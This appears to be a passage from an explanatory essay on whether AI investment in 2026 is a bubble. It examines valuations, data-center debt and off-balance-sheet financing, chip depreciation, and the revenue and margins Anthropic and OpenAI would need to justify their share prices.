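A shortage is weaker evidence when the product sells for less than it costs to provide. Wenger thinks that investors and lenders heavily subsidize AI use, and that competition prevents developers from raising prices. Customers who want more at today's price might want much less at a price that covered the full cost. He puts the chance of a major correction at about 75%, though he doesn't doubt the technology or the demand for it. Physical limits haven't kept spending down either. According to Landoni and Wang, Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta invested about $411 billion in 2025 and, as of July 2026, planned to invest $720 billion to $745 billion that year.

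### Price-earnings ratios in 2000 and 2026

The claim that higher earnings have driven share prices was doubtful in 2025 but is true of 2026. The forward price-earnings ratio divides a share's price by the earnings analysts expect over the next 12 months. For the S&P 500, it reached 23.1 in October 2025, mainly because prices had risen, according to John Butters, an analyst at the data company FactSet. By November 5, 2026, it had fallen to 17.7, below its ten-year average of 19.1, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Forward P/E Falls to 17.7* (2026). Between the start of 2026 and late October, expected earnings rose by 31% and the ratio fell by 13.5%, according to EconoTimes' *S&P 500 Profit Forecasts Climb 31% as Valuation Multiple Falls* (2026). The index therefore rose by 13.3% (1.31 × 0.865 = 1.133).

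| Measure | Early 2000 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 price ÷ expected earnings | roughly 25 | 17.7 (November 5) |
| S&P 500 price ÷ average real earnings over ten years (CAPE) | about 44 | 41 (October 1) |
| Leading equipment supplier's price ÷ earnings | Cisco, almost 150 | Nvidia, about 18 (October 19, expected earnings) |

The market is much cheaper than in 2000 on expected earnings but almost as expensive on CAPE. The measures differ because profits have risen so quickly. Together, the October figures imply that analysts expect next year's earnings to be more than twice the average of the past ten years. Shares are reasonably priced if those profits last, but investors would be paying about 40 times earnings if profits fell back to that average. In March, John Higgins of the research firm Capital Economics thought the bubble in valuations had burst and was more worried about earnings,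 according to Rogelberg (2026).

Analysts have recently been too cautious. In October 2025 they expected S&P 500 companies to earn about $305 per share of the index in 2026, and the latest figure is $367. For 2027 they expect about $428, according to MarketWatch's *Analysts see record S&P 500 earnings next year* (2026). Over the past 25 years, though, their start-of-year forecasts have been 5.9% too high on average. An error of that size would cut earnings growth in 2027 from about 16% to about 10%, which would be disappointing but not disastrous.

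Accounting rules may be a bigger problem, because they make profits look high while investment is growing. If a cloud company buys $100 billion of chips, the chip maker counts the whole sale right away, but the cloud company spreads the cost over the years it expects to use the chips, perhaps $20 billion a year for five years. The two companies' combined profits therefore rise sharply in the first year and bear most of the cost later. *Wall Street's 2027 outlook for the stock market* (Ro, 2026) reports that strategists expect these delayed costs, called depreciation, to reduce earnings more and more. Nvidia's low ratio depends on its customers continuing to buy, and its shares fell in the autumn sell-off despite that ratio.

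Price-earnings ratios are little help in judging Anthropic and OpenAI, which lose money. Their valuations depend much more on the argument about uncertain growth.

### Who paid for the data centers

The claim about cash is out of date. In October 2025, analysts at the bank ING wrote that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had paid for their investments with cash from their businesses, which reassured the analysts about the companies' debts. Investment has since grown much faster than those businesses. Meta's planned investment for 2026 equals 65% to 72% of its 2025 revenue, and Microsoft's equals 62%. Few companies have that much left after paying their staff and other bills. Alphabet and Meta have begun to issue shares, and AI-related companies have sold more than four times as much debt in 2026 as in all of 2025. The cloud companies' older businesses still give them far more protection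 than most telecom builders had in 2000, but no longer cover the whole cost of their investment.

### The record of technology shares

Technology investors have done well over the long run despite the tech crash. Elroy Dimson, Paul Marsh and Mike Staunton, who compile a yearbook of market returns for the bank UBS, found that technology shares returned 14.1% a year over the 29 years to the end of 2025, compared with 10.0% for the whole US market. At those rates, $100 would have become about $4,600 in technology and $1,600 in the market. Even someone who bought the technology sector in March 2000 would be ahead of the market, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report reminds that hot tech doesn’t equate with bubbles* (2026). Railroads shrank from 63% of the US stock market in 1900 to about 1% today, yet their shares have also beaten the market since 1900. Dimson and his colleagues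 conclude that investors sometimes expect too little of new industries as well as too much.

This is good evidence against avoiding a technology just because its shares have soared, but weaker evidence that buyers at the peak paid a fair price. The 29-year period began before the worst excesses of the tech bubble and ended before the sell-off of autumn 2026. Someone who bought in March 2000 also had to wait 15 years for the Nasdaq to recover.

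Returns for a whole sector also don't show how its most expensive companies performed. Cisco's shares, for example, took more than 25 years to recover from the dot-com crash. A fund that tracks the sector keeps buying new companies as they grow, so a few huge winners can make up for many failures. An investor who holds one stock doesn't have that protection. Landoni and Wang recall that one of them put his savings into a single internet stock before the crash and lost almost everything. The same money in an S&P 500 fund would have gained about 400% by late 2025.

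Because AI developers compete with one another, their valuations can each look reasonable and still be too high in total. Suppose that one of three developers will be worth $4 trillion and the other two will be worth nothing. If each has the same chance of winning, each is worth about $1.3 trillion today, ignoring the time shareholders must wait. But if each developer's shareholders believe that their own company has a one-in-two chance, they will value it at $2 trillion, making the three worth $6 trillion together. Shareholders who buy at those prices will, as a group, lose a third of their money. More than one developer could succeed, which would make higher combined valuations easier to justify, but only if competition left enough profit to share.

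## The view that debt brings back the housing danger

Critics who compare AI with the housing bubble worry less about the developers' shares than about the data centers. Developers sell shares, but other companies build most of the data centers that serve them, increasingly with borrowed money, and need the developers' payments to repay it. A fall in AI revenue would therefore reach lenders too. Feeley (2026), in *The Next Fannie Mae Is Made of GPUs*, compares this debt to that of Fannie Mae, the mortgage company that the US government rescued in 2008, and expects the government to end up with the risk again. (GPUs are the chips that run most AI models.)

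Central banks have made a more cautious version of the argument. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on November 26, calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that trouble in one market is now more likely to spread to others. It adds that little trouble has spread so far, despite repeated swings in what investors expect AI companies to earn.

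### One dollar's route to the lenders

Suppose a developer signs a compute commitment to pay a data-center company $1 a year for five years. The company shows lenders the contract, borrows $3 at 8% interest to buy chips, and repays the loan over the same five years. About 75 cents of each dollar goes to the lenders and perhaps 15 cents to electricity and staff, which leaves 10 cents for the owners. If the developer can pay only 80 cents, the company can't cover both its running costs and its loan.

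The lenders may be bond funds, life insurers or private credit funds, which invest the money of savers and pensioners. The dollar comes from the developer's customers and, if the developer is losing money, partly from investors who bought its new shares.

A large cloud company often stands between the AI developer and the lenders. According to *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic had no public credit rating in March and could not have supported this much borrowing on their own. They usually rent computing power from a cloud company, which may rent the building from a property company. Lenders to the property company rely on the cloud company's promise to pay rent. If the developer stops paying, the cloud company still owes that rent, so its shareholders take the loss first.

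### How much the industry has borrowed

The large cloud companies issued an average of $28 billion of bonds a year from 2020 to 2024 and about $120 billion in 2025. The Bank of England expects them to issue more than $305 billion in 2026, or about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The Bank expects the industry to need even more money in 2027.

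The Federal Reserve, which also counts other borrowers, found that companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt tied to advanced computing by October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*). Such debt made up about 31% of new borrowing by non-financial companies with good credit ratings, up from less than 6% in 2023. The Bank's percentage is much lower because it counts only the cloud companies' bonds and compares them with a worldwide total.

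Stefan Hepp, who teaches at the University of Chicago, has estimated how much AI debt of each kind is outstanding. His figures appear in Chicago Booth's *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?*

| Kind of debt | Amount outstanding | Main source of repayment |
|---|---|---|
| Bonds issued by the large cloud companies | $520 billion | All of the company's income |
| Loans to particular data-center projects | $250 billion | Rent from the data center's tenants |
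| Private credit | $200 billion | Mostly rent and computing fees |
| Infrastructure and asset-backed bonds | $60 billion | Rent from one or more data centers |
| Loans secured on chips and other equipment | $35 billion | Computing fees, or sale of the chips |

Cloud companies that can also repay their debt from advertising, shopping or ordinary software owe about half of the nearly $1.1 trillion total. The other half depends much more directly on AI. The private credit figure is the least certain, because these loans are private and Hepp had to estimate it. If it is right, AI accounts for a tenth or more of all private credit, which the Financial Stability Board, an international body of regulators, put at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion at the end of 2024.

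Some borrowers are much weaker than others. Oracle owed about $108 billion in November 2025, far more relative to its profits than Microsoft or Alphabet did. CoreWeave owed about $19 billion in September 2025, much of it secured on chips. OpenAI had borrowed little itself, but the Financial Times calculated that companies working with it had taken on or were negotiating nearly $100 billion of debt. These figures are a year old, and the industry has borrowed heavily since.

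### Keeping debt off the balance sheet

A technology company can also have a data center built without reporting the debt. It sets up a special-purpose company, usually with a private credit firm as the majority owner, and the new company borrows in its own name. The technology company promises to rent the finished building. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, calls this "shadow borrowing" in *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026).

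Meta's Hyperion data center in Louisiana is an example. Meta sold 80% of the project to funds run by Blue Owl, a private credit firm, for about $2.5 billion. The jointly owned company then borrowed $27 billion in October 2025, which is about 90% of the project's total cost of about $30 billion. A family that buys a house with 10% down borrows the same share.

Meta has agreed to five leases of four years each, from 2029 to 2049, when the debt falls due. It can leave at the end of any lease, but the owners would then sell the property, and Meta would have to pay the difference if the price fell below a guaranteed minimum. Van Nieuwerburgh notes that Meta reports neither the future rent nor the guarantee as a liability, even though it is certain to pay one or the other. The special-purpose company pays 6.58% interest, at least 1 percentage point more than Meta would pay on its own bonds, a difference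 of more than $5 billion over the life of the debt. In his view, Meta accepts the extra cost because low reported debt protects its credit rating and share price.

The Fed found more than $3 trillion of obligations outside the balance sheets of seven companies: Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle. More than $1 trillion is rent on leases that have not started. The rest is guarantees and contracts that require payment even if the buyer does not use what it ordered. The Bank of England estimates slightly more than $4 trillion for the large cloud companies, but that includes debt they already report, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026).

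The $3 trillion is the most the companies could have to pay, added up over many years without discounting, so it would be wrong to call it hidden debt. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *How to Read an AI Headline*, reviewed the seven companies' filings and found that most of it is their own leases and orders. Only about 4% is guarantees for other companies. The largest of Nvidia's guarantees, for a campus in Ohio, could cost up to $105 billion, but only if the tenant becomes insolvent or fails to pay. Even so, the leases and orders will make it hard for these companies to cut spending quickly if demand is lower than expected.

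### Anthropic's $900 billion of commitments

Anthropic disclosed $895.4 billion of future spending commitments, mostly for computing, on November 2 and raised the figure to $900.9 billion eight days later. Of that, $70.7 billion is due in the year after September 30, 2026, about half is due by the end of 2030, and the last payments are due in 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that the total excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion of expected computing payments. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about $17 billion, or $68 billion a year at that pace, so the coming year's payments are slightly larger than its current annualized revenue. The company can afford them if revenue keeps growing quickly, and the $119.5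 billion from its share sales would cover about 20 months of payments at the coming year's rate.

These commitments magnify gains and losses much as debt does. Suppose a developer has revenue of $100 billion, a fixed computing bill of $70 billion and other costs of $20 billion, leaving a profit of $10 billion. If revenue falls by 20%, it makes a loss of $10 billion. If it could also cut its computing bill by 20%, it would still make a profit of $4 billion.

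Anthropic's computing commitments are less of a burden than a $900 billion loan would be, because it hasn't received the computing power yet. It must pay Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110.0 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, but only as the capacity is delivered, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). Many of the payments are also far in the future. At a discount rate of 8%, with payments spread evenly within each period, the $900.9 billion is worth roughly $570 billion today.

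Whether Anthropic can cancel its commitments makes a big difference. About $214 billion of the $895 billion depends on conditions in the contracts or comes with termination rights, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). That leaves about $682 billion that is harder to escape. A right to cancel for any reason would let Anthropic cut its bill if its revenue fell, but a right to cancel only when a supplier delivers late would not.

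But any cancellation right that protects Anthropic puts its suppliers' lenders at risk. Hepp warns that a ten-year contract offers them little protection if the customer can cancel it after 90 days. In the earlier example, the lenders were willing to lend $3 because they expected five years of payments. If they could count on only 90 days, they would have to rely mostly on the chips for repayment.

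### How Broadcom helps Anthropic buy its chips

Circular financing can involve guarantees as well as cash. In June 2026 the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone set up a special-purpose company to borrow $35 billion for Anthropic's computing. The company buys chips from Broadcom and leases them to Anthropic, whose payments repay the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, the company will sell the chips, and Broadcom has promised to cover any debt the sale doesn't repay. Because of this promise, the safest part of the debt carries an interest rate close to Broadcom's own.

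Broadcom therefore helps its customer borrow money that pays for Broadcom chips. In November it also bought Anthropic shares, so some of the cash available for the lease payments came from Broadcom.

The guarantee is least reliable when lenders are likely to need it. Broadcom would probably have to pay during a slump in AI, when its own chip sales were falling and used chips were cheap. Hepp compares the guarantee to those that insurers gave on mortgage bonds before 2008. The insurers could not pay when many of those bonds failed together.

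A circular deal is not necessarily a sign of a bubble. In *Straight talk about circular deals in AI*, written in late 2025, Lamont says he would worry if such deals led to companies selling shares to outside investors, high and perhaps hidden leverage, or misleading revenue and profit figures. He did not see these in most of the deals announced at the time. For instance, when AMD agreed to supply chips to OpenAI, it gave OpenAI the right to receive AMD shares if the two companies met certain conditions. No outside investor bought overpriced shares as part of that deal. Lamont also notes that DuPont, a chemical company that supplied General Motors, bought General Motors shares in 1917 and held them very profitably for 40 years.

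The Broadcom arrangement looks worse on Lamont's tests:

- **Shares sold to outsiders:** The June deal involved only debt, but Anthropic has since sold shares to the public.
- **Leverage:** The special-purpose company's $35 billion of debt is not on Anthropic's books.
- **Misleading figures:** Broadcom really does deliver the chips, and outside lenders supply most of the cash. But a sale that depends on the seller's guarantee is weaker evidence of demand than one the customer could have financed alone.

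The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) raises the last problem for the whole industry, warning that circular financing makes the underlying demand for AI hard to judge. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) goes further and argues that cloud companies helped inflate developers' valuations by investing at prices they set themselves and then earning the money back as computing revenue. That criticism is less convincing for Anthropic now that anyone can buy or sell its shares, but it still applies to private funding rounds.

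### Better borrowers, but fewer of them

Most of this debt is safer than a subprime mortgage because the borrower or its main tenant is a large, profitable company, not a household with poor credit. Amazon and Microsoft could lose a great deal on AI and still pay their rent.

AI lenders depend on a small number of companies. Pooling many subprime mortgages failed to protect investors in 2008, and a data center is even less diversified because it often has only one tenant. Several of the biggest tenants also sell computing power to the same few developers. An investor who owns cloud-company bonds, a data-center fund and a private credit fund may seem well diversified, but all three could lose money if OpenAI or Anthropic cut its payments.

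Lenders also show early signs of repeating a practice from the mortgage boom. Van Nieuwerburgh cites a 2026 paper by Pedro Gete and Amparo Mercader, who argue that some lenders now make data-center mortgages to sell them to investors. A lender that plans to sell a loan has less reason to check whether the borrower can repay it.

### Collateral that ages in years

A house can last for generations, but AI chips and servers have a useful life of only four to six years, according to Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books* (2026). Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a large campus for training AI costs about $8.2 billion, of which $5.6 billion goes on computing equipment. The building and its power supply last much longer, but they can become outdated if new chips need more electricity or different cooling.

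Chip lenders know this and ask for faster repayment than mortgage lenders do. Suppose a company borrows $80 against $100 of chips and repays $16 a year, not counting interest. The loan is safe if the chips lose 30% of their remaining value each year, but not if they lose 40%:

| End of year | Loan still owed | Chips' value if it falls 30% a year | Chips' value if it falls 40% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
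| 1 | $64 | $70 | $60 |
| 2 | $48 | $49 | $36 |
| 3 | $32 | $34 | $22 |
| 4 | $16 | $24 | $13 |
| 5 | $0 | $17 | $8 |

If the customer stopped paying after two years, the lender would recover all its money in the first case but lose $12 of the remaining $48 in the second. The outcome depends on how good the next generation of chips is and how many people want the old ones. Nobody has much evidence about either. If several developers failed together, lenders would have to sell many used chips at once, and prices would fall further, as home prices did when lenders sold foreclosed houses.

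### Lenders who can wait

Much of the riskiest data-center debt belongs to life insurers, funds that buy low-rated bonds, and private credit funds, including some open to individual investors. Hepp notes that many of these lenders don't depend heavily on short-term borrowing, so they can wait or renegotiate when a borrower gets into trouble. Bear Stearns couldn't do this because it relied on overnight loans.

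The largest US banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to large technology firms, data-center builders, special-purpose companies, private credit funds and utilities, according to the Fed. That figure overstates their risk from AI because it includes lending to very profitable companies. Banks also tend to hold the safer layers of the debt. But the BIS warns that trouble could reach banks through the credit lines they provide to special-purpose companies and private credit funds.

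In a stress test, Hepp estimated that lenders would lose $60 billion to $140 billion if AI-related shares lost $10 trillion to $14 trillion. That is about 6% to 13% of the debt in his table, compared with about 22% for subprime mortgages. His estimate depends heavily on his assumptions, and the losses would be larger if companies kept borrowing at the current pace before a crash. In March, Van Nieuwerburgh thought it was too early to say that the debt threatened the whole financial system.

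### Do the lenders need prices to rise?

Unlike mortgage lenders in the 2000s, lenders who accept chips as collateral expect the chips to lose value, so chip prices and lending can't push each other up in the same way.

AI lenders rely indirectly on high share prices, because developers pay part of their computing bills by selling shares. While investors are eager to buy, developers can sign large contracts, and data-center companies can borrow against those contracts. The new capacity helps developers grow, which supports their share prices. If investors lost interest, an unprofitable developer would have trouble paying for computing it had already ordered. This is closer to the mistake telecom lenders made in the 1990s, when they counted on future share sales, than to the one mortgage lenders made in the 2000s.

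Some borrowers also need to refinance, because their construction loans may come due within a few years, long before the data center has earned back its cost. In PREA Quarterly (2026), a property investment journal, an analyst who had worried about these deadlines said the danger had eased because companies were selling new bonds to pay for data centers. This works only while investors keep buying the bonds, and they may become reluctant if AI developers' revenue grows too slowly to cover the commitments behind the bonds.

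## Can profits grow into the prices?

Anthropic and OpenAI will have to grow a great deal to pay for the computing they have ordered and to justify their share prices. In *The Economics Behind the Collapse of the AI Bubble*, the economist Dean Baker (2026) writes that it is almost impossible to tell a story in which the two companies earn the $1 trillion or more of yearly revenue they would need. People who bought Anthropic's shares at the IPO must believe some version of that story, and we can work backwards from the price they paid to get a good idea of which version.

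### What a $1.5 trillion price requires

The IPO price of $83 a share valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, as Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, reported. Suppose shareholders want a return of 10% a year for ten years, and the company pays no dividends and issues no new shares. The whole return must then come from a rise in the company's value, to $1.5 trillion × 1.1¹⁰, or $3.9 trillion. If investors in 2036 pay 25 times a year's earnings, Anthropic needs a profit of about $156 billion. If it keeps 25 cents of each dollar of revenue as profit, it needs revenue of $622 billion. In general:

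revenue needed = V × (1 + r)ⁿ ÷ (M × m)

Here V is today's valuation, r the required return, n the number of years, M the price-earnings ratio at the end, and m the profit margin after all costs and taxes.

To reach $622 billion in annual sales, Anthropic would have to grow nearly 25% a year for a decade, to about nine times its third-quarter pace of $68 billion a year. Its sales would then be close to Amazon's 2024 sales of $638 billion, and its profits would have to be higher than Nvidia's in its 2026 fiscal year.

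The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Revenue needed in ten years | Growth needed each year |
|---|---|---|
| None | $622 billion | 25% |
| Profit margin of 40% | $389 billion | 19% |
| Profit margin of 10% | $1.56 trillion | 37% |
| Shares at 15 times earnings in 2036 | $1.04 trillion | 31% |
| Required return of 15% | $971 billion | 30% |
| Number of shares grows 2% a year | $759 billion | 27% |
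| Even chance that the shares end up worthless | $1.24 trillion | 34% |
| Share price of $120 instead of $83 | $900 billion | 30% |

The profit margin matters most and is the hardest number to guess. The share price matters less because its effect is spread over ten years of growth, so a price 45% higher adds only about 5 percentage points to the growth Anthropic needs each year. The latest price is in doubt. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading* (2026) gives a close of $91.88 on December 4, which is hard to reconcile with trading near $120 the day before. At $91.88, Anthropic would need to grow 26% a year. Pessimistic assumptions also compound. If the margin were 10% and the shares traded at 15 times earnings, Anthropic would need $2.6 trillion of revenue and growth of 44% a year.

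Even 25 times earnings is a fairly generous assumption for 2036. If Anthropic then paid out all its profits and investors still wanted a 10% annual return, profits would have to grow 6% a year forever to justify that price.

The row with an even chance of failure matters because a 10% return has to be an average over good and bad outcomes. If half the possible futures leave shareholders with nothing, the other half must be worth twice as much. Analysts often allow for this risk by requiring a higher return instead. Baker did this for Nvidia and found that its profits would have to reach 25% of all corporate earnings by 2036 at a required return of 15%, or 30% at a required return of 20%. Over ten years, requiring 15% instead of 10% is equivalent to assuming about a one-in-three chance of total loss.

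PitchBook (2026), a research firm that covers private companies, did a more detailed calculation before Anthropic's accounts were public. It concluded that Anthropic needed $345 billion to $450 billion of revenue by 2030 to justify its May valuation of $965 billion. Reaching that from the third-quarter pace would take growth of roughly 50% to 60% a year, compared with 25% in the simple calculation. Scaled up in proportion to the IPO price, PitchBook's range becomes about $540 billion to $700 billion by 2030. The simple calculation doesn't require that much revenue until six years later.

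PitchBook's path also requires a gross margin of 40% to 50%. Gross margin is the percentage of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers, before research, marketing and other expenses. PitchBook estimated it at about 44% in the second quarter, and calculated that the company's fair value would fall by 70% to 81% if the margin dropped below 35%. The value would fall so much because the other expenses don't shrink with the gross margin. If they take 30% of revenue, a drop in gross margin from 45% to 34% cuts profit from 15% of revenue to 4%.

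### Anthropic's growth and costs

Anthropic's revenue was $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Quarterly revenue grew by about 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. The increase also shrank in dollars, from about $6.9 billion in the second quarter to $5.4 billion in the third.

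Growth of 47% a quarter, which would multiply revenue by almost five in a year, is still far more than the price requires. Revenue would reach $622 billion if it doubled over the next year, grew by 50% the year after, and then grew by 15% a year for the remaining eight years. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes from Anthropic's IPO filing that the company expects its growth to slow, possibly significantly. The slowdown so far is consistent with the price, but another few quarters like it would close most of the gap between current growth and the growth the price requires.

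Anthropic's operating margin is further from the level needed to justify its price. In the third quarter it had an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second. Anthropic attributed the loss mainly to the cost of computing bought at short notice. It usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, but demand was higher than it had expected and it spent $5 billion on more expensive hardware, according to *Anthropic's quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (Deutscher, 2026). A program that matches employees' donations to charity accounted for another $2 billion of the quarter's costs.

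Anthropic prefers an adjusted figure that excludes the charitable costs and staff pay in shares. On that measure it made $2.5 billion, or 15% of revenue, down from 19% in the second quarter. Excluding the donations is reasonable if the program is temporary, but the figure should count pay in shares, because it reduces the other shareholders' portion of future profits.

A 25% margin after tax requires about 32% before tax at the US corporate rate of 21%. That is roughly twice Anthropic's adjusted margin, but it is plausible. According to Parekh, Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure fell from $2.51 per dollar of revenue in early 2025 to 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. If the short-notice capacity had cost half as much, the adjusted margin in the third quarter would have been nearly 30%.

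Research spending is the largest obstacle to profits. Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion on computing for model research in the first half of 2026, about 60% of its revenue, and over $3 billion on marketing, according to *Anthropic's S-1 embodies all the contradictions of the AI boom* (Garfinkle, 2026). A drug company can stop research on a successful drug and sell it under patent for years. An AI developer that stopped training new models would look very profitable for perhaps a few quarters, until its customers moved to a better model. Most of this research is therefore probably a permanent cost of staying in business.

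### A $94 billion loss on paper

Anthropic reported a net loss of $104 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026. According to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026), $94 billion of that loss was an accounting charge from convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares.

Suppose an investor lends a company $100 in exchange for a note that can be converted into ten shares. When the shares are worth $10 each, the note is worth about $100. If they rise to $40, the note is worth $400, because the investor can swap it for ten shares. A company that reports its notes at market value must then show a debt of $400 instead of $100 and record the $300 difference as a loss, even though it pays out no cash. When the investor converts the note, the company hands over ten shares and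 the debt disappears.

Anthropic's reported loss therefore grows as its valuation rises, and a fall in its valuation would produce a gain. Existing shareholders do bear a cost, since the lender gets $400 of shares for $100. But that cost already appears in the larger number of shares behind the $1.5 trillion valuation, so subtracting the accounting loss as well would count it twice.

*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that the notes are in effect already converted. Anthropic is close to breaking even, which is unusual for a company growing this fast. It had an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of the year, and held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. Mowshowitz calls the company profitable because its operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash over the same six months, but that goes a little too far, since cash flow doesn't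 count pay in shares as an expense.

### OpenAI's larger losses

OpenAI's revenue rose almost 50% in the third quarter, to $10 billion, but its adjusted operating loss grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion (Dina 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). The table's first-quarter figures for OpenAI come from Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, which cites The Information and cautions that they may not be comparable.

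| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Anthropic's adjusted operating margin | about −13% | 19% | 15% |
| OpenAI's revenue | about $5.7 billion | $6.7 billion | $10.0 billion |
| OpenAI's adjusted operating margin | about −122% | −150% | −109% |

OpenAI's loss grew in the third quarter, and its margin improved only because revenue grew faster. Its revenue rose by $3.3 billion and its costs by $4.1 billion, so each extra dollar of revenue came with about $1.24 of extra costs. Anthropic's extra costs were about 94 cents per extra dollar of revenue, on adjusted figures. OpenAI's loss also excludes $2.6 billion of share-based pay, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal. With that pay included, OpenAI lost $1.35 for every dollar of revenue.

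Anthropic's lead in revenue is smaller than it looks, because Anthropic and OpenAI count sales through cloud companies differently. If a customer pays $100 for a model and the cloud company keeps $20, Anthropic records $100 of revenue and $20 of costs. For some such sales, OpenAI records only the $80 it receives, which leaves the same profit.

OpenAI told investors that its annualized revenue, the latest pace extended over a year, was roughly $50 billion at the end of September. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that this was $20 billion less than a figure the company had given them a month earlier, and that critics took the gap as a sign that AI companies had oversold their business. Annualized figures deserve some suspicion anyway, since four times OpenAI's third-quarter revenue is $40 billion, about $10 billion less than the figure for the end of September.

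To justify a valuation of $1.25 trillion under the same assumptions as for Anthropic, OpenAI would need an annual profit of $130 billion on revenue of about $519 billion in ten years. Its revenue would have to grow 29% a year from an annual pace of $40 billion, or 26% from $50 billion. Selling new shares to cover three years of losses at the current rate, about 3.5% of its valuation each year, would add only a little over 1 percentage point to the annual growth it needs. The bigger problem is raising its margin from −109% to the 25% that these figures assume.

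Together the two companies would need about $1.1 trillion of yearly revenue by 2036 to justify their share prices. Baker's figure is about right as an estimate of that revenue, but he wrongly presents it as what the companies need to be profitable. Anthropic is near break-even on a small fraction of that amount.

Whether $1.1 trillion is absurd depends on what AI replaces. The research firm Gartner put worldwide spending on software at about $1.2 trillion in 2025, and two companies are unlikely to earn nearly that much by selling better software. American employers pay more than $15 trillion a year in wages and benefits. If AI can do much of the work they pay for, $1.1 trillion looks much more modest, although the developers would still have to keep competitors from taking the money.

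### Baker's case that AI is cheap

Baker's main argument is that Chinese competitors' open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines, can do the vast majority of what people and companies want from AI. He thinks almost no one has any use for the most advanced models. By his figures, leading American models cost $10 to $40 per million output tokens, and top Chinese models cost $0.28 to $6. A million tokens is enough for about 75 papers of 20 pages each, which Qwen 3.8 Flash, from the Chinese company Alibaba, would write for 47 cents in total.

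OpenAI and Anthropic also sell cheap models, at about 50 cents per million output tokens. Baker calculates that at that price they would have to sell a billion billion tokens a year to bring in $500 billion, and he finds demand on that scale implausible. Krugman similarly argues that Chinese models keep prices down, but he gives no calculation.

Baker took his price ranges from an answer by Google's Gemini model, so the exact numbers may be off, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much. His token count is less convincing. AI agents use most of their tokens on work that no person reads, such as searching through files and testing code, so the total isn't impossible just because nobody could read 75 trillion papers. Google said in October 2025 that it was processing 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month. Baker's total is about 64 times what Google would process in a year at that rate, and the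 true multiple is higher because Google's figure includes input tokens. That is a lot of growth, but the industry has seen similar growth before.

His claim that almost no one needs frontier models is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's sales. Customers paid the company $17 billion in three months, even though they could have downloaded cheap Chinese models instead. One likely reason is the cost of mistakes. Suppose a programming task costs $4 with a frontier model and 4 cents with a cheap one. The frontier model succeeds 90% of the time and the cheap one 70%, and each failure takes up $50 of an engineer's time. Including the engineer's time, the task costs an average of $9 with the frontier model and about $15 with the cheap one.

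But the same example shows how Baker could be right. Once the cheap model succeeds more than about 82% of the time, it becomes the better choice, even though the frontier model still makes fewer mistakes. The frontier model would have to keep improving, or move on to harder tasks where failures cost more, to justify its price. Profits depend on how long the best models stay far enough ahead, and nobody has a good way to forecast that.

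### How readily customers switch

Customers seem to move quickly between developers. Anthropic passed OpenAI in quarterly revenue for the first time in the second quarter. In the third, OpenAI recovered by releasing new models, cutting prices aggressively and putting more effort into agents, and its president said its business with companies had doubled. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower growth partly to users' dislike of several of its models and to the strength of OpenAI's Astra, and expects Anthropic's growth to pick up again. In late October, Google released Gemini 4 Carbon, which beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on several tests, according to Deutscher.

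This supports the reply to Baker, because customers were chasing better models and not just the cheapest ones. But it is bad for profit margins, because if customers leave within months when a rival's model improves, a developer can't charge much more than the rival and can never stop paying for research. Even if people will always want the best model, a developer may not know whether it will be the one selling it.

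Falling prices explain very little of the slowdown in Anthropic's revenue growth. Price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, but without them revenue would have grown by only a little over 50%, instead of 47%. Competition on price may just be starting, though. Every rival can now see from Anthropic's filing how much it earns, and Parekh expects OpenAI to set its prices accordingly.

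Baker (2026), in *After the AI Bubble Crashes*, notes that Chinese models have been gaining share on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can choose among many companies' models. Its users can switch models easily, and its rankings count tokens, so a cheap model can rank high without earning much. Baker adds that an index of Chinese AI and technology shares fell 40% even as the models gained users. The fall in share prices may worry American investors more than the gain in users, because the cheap sellers could win much of the market without making much money either. The gains from AI would then go mostly to its customers.

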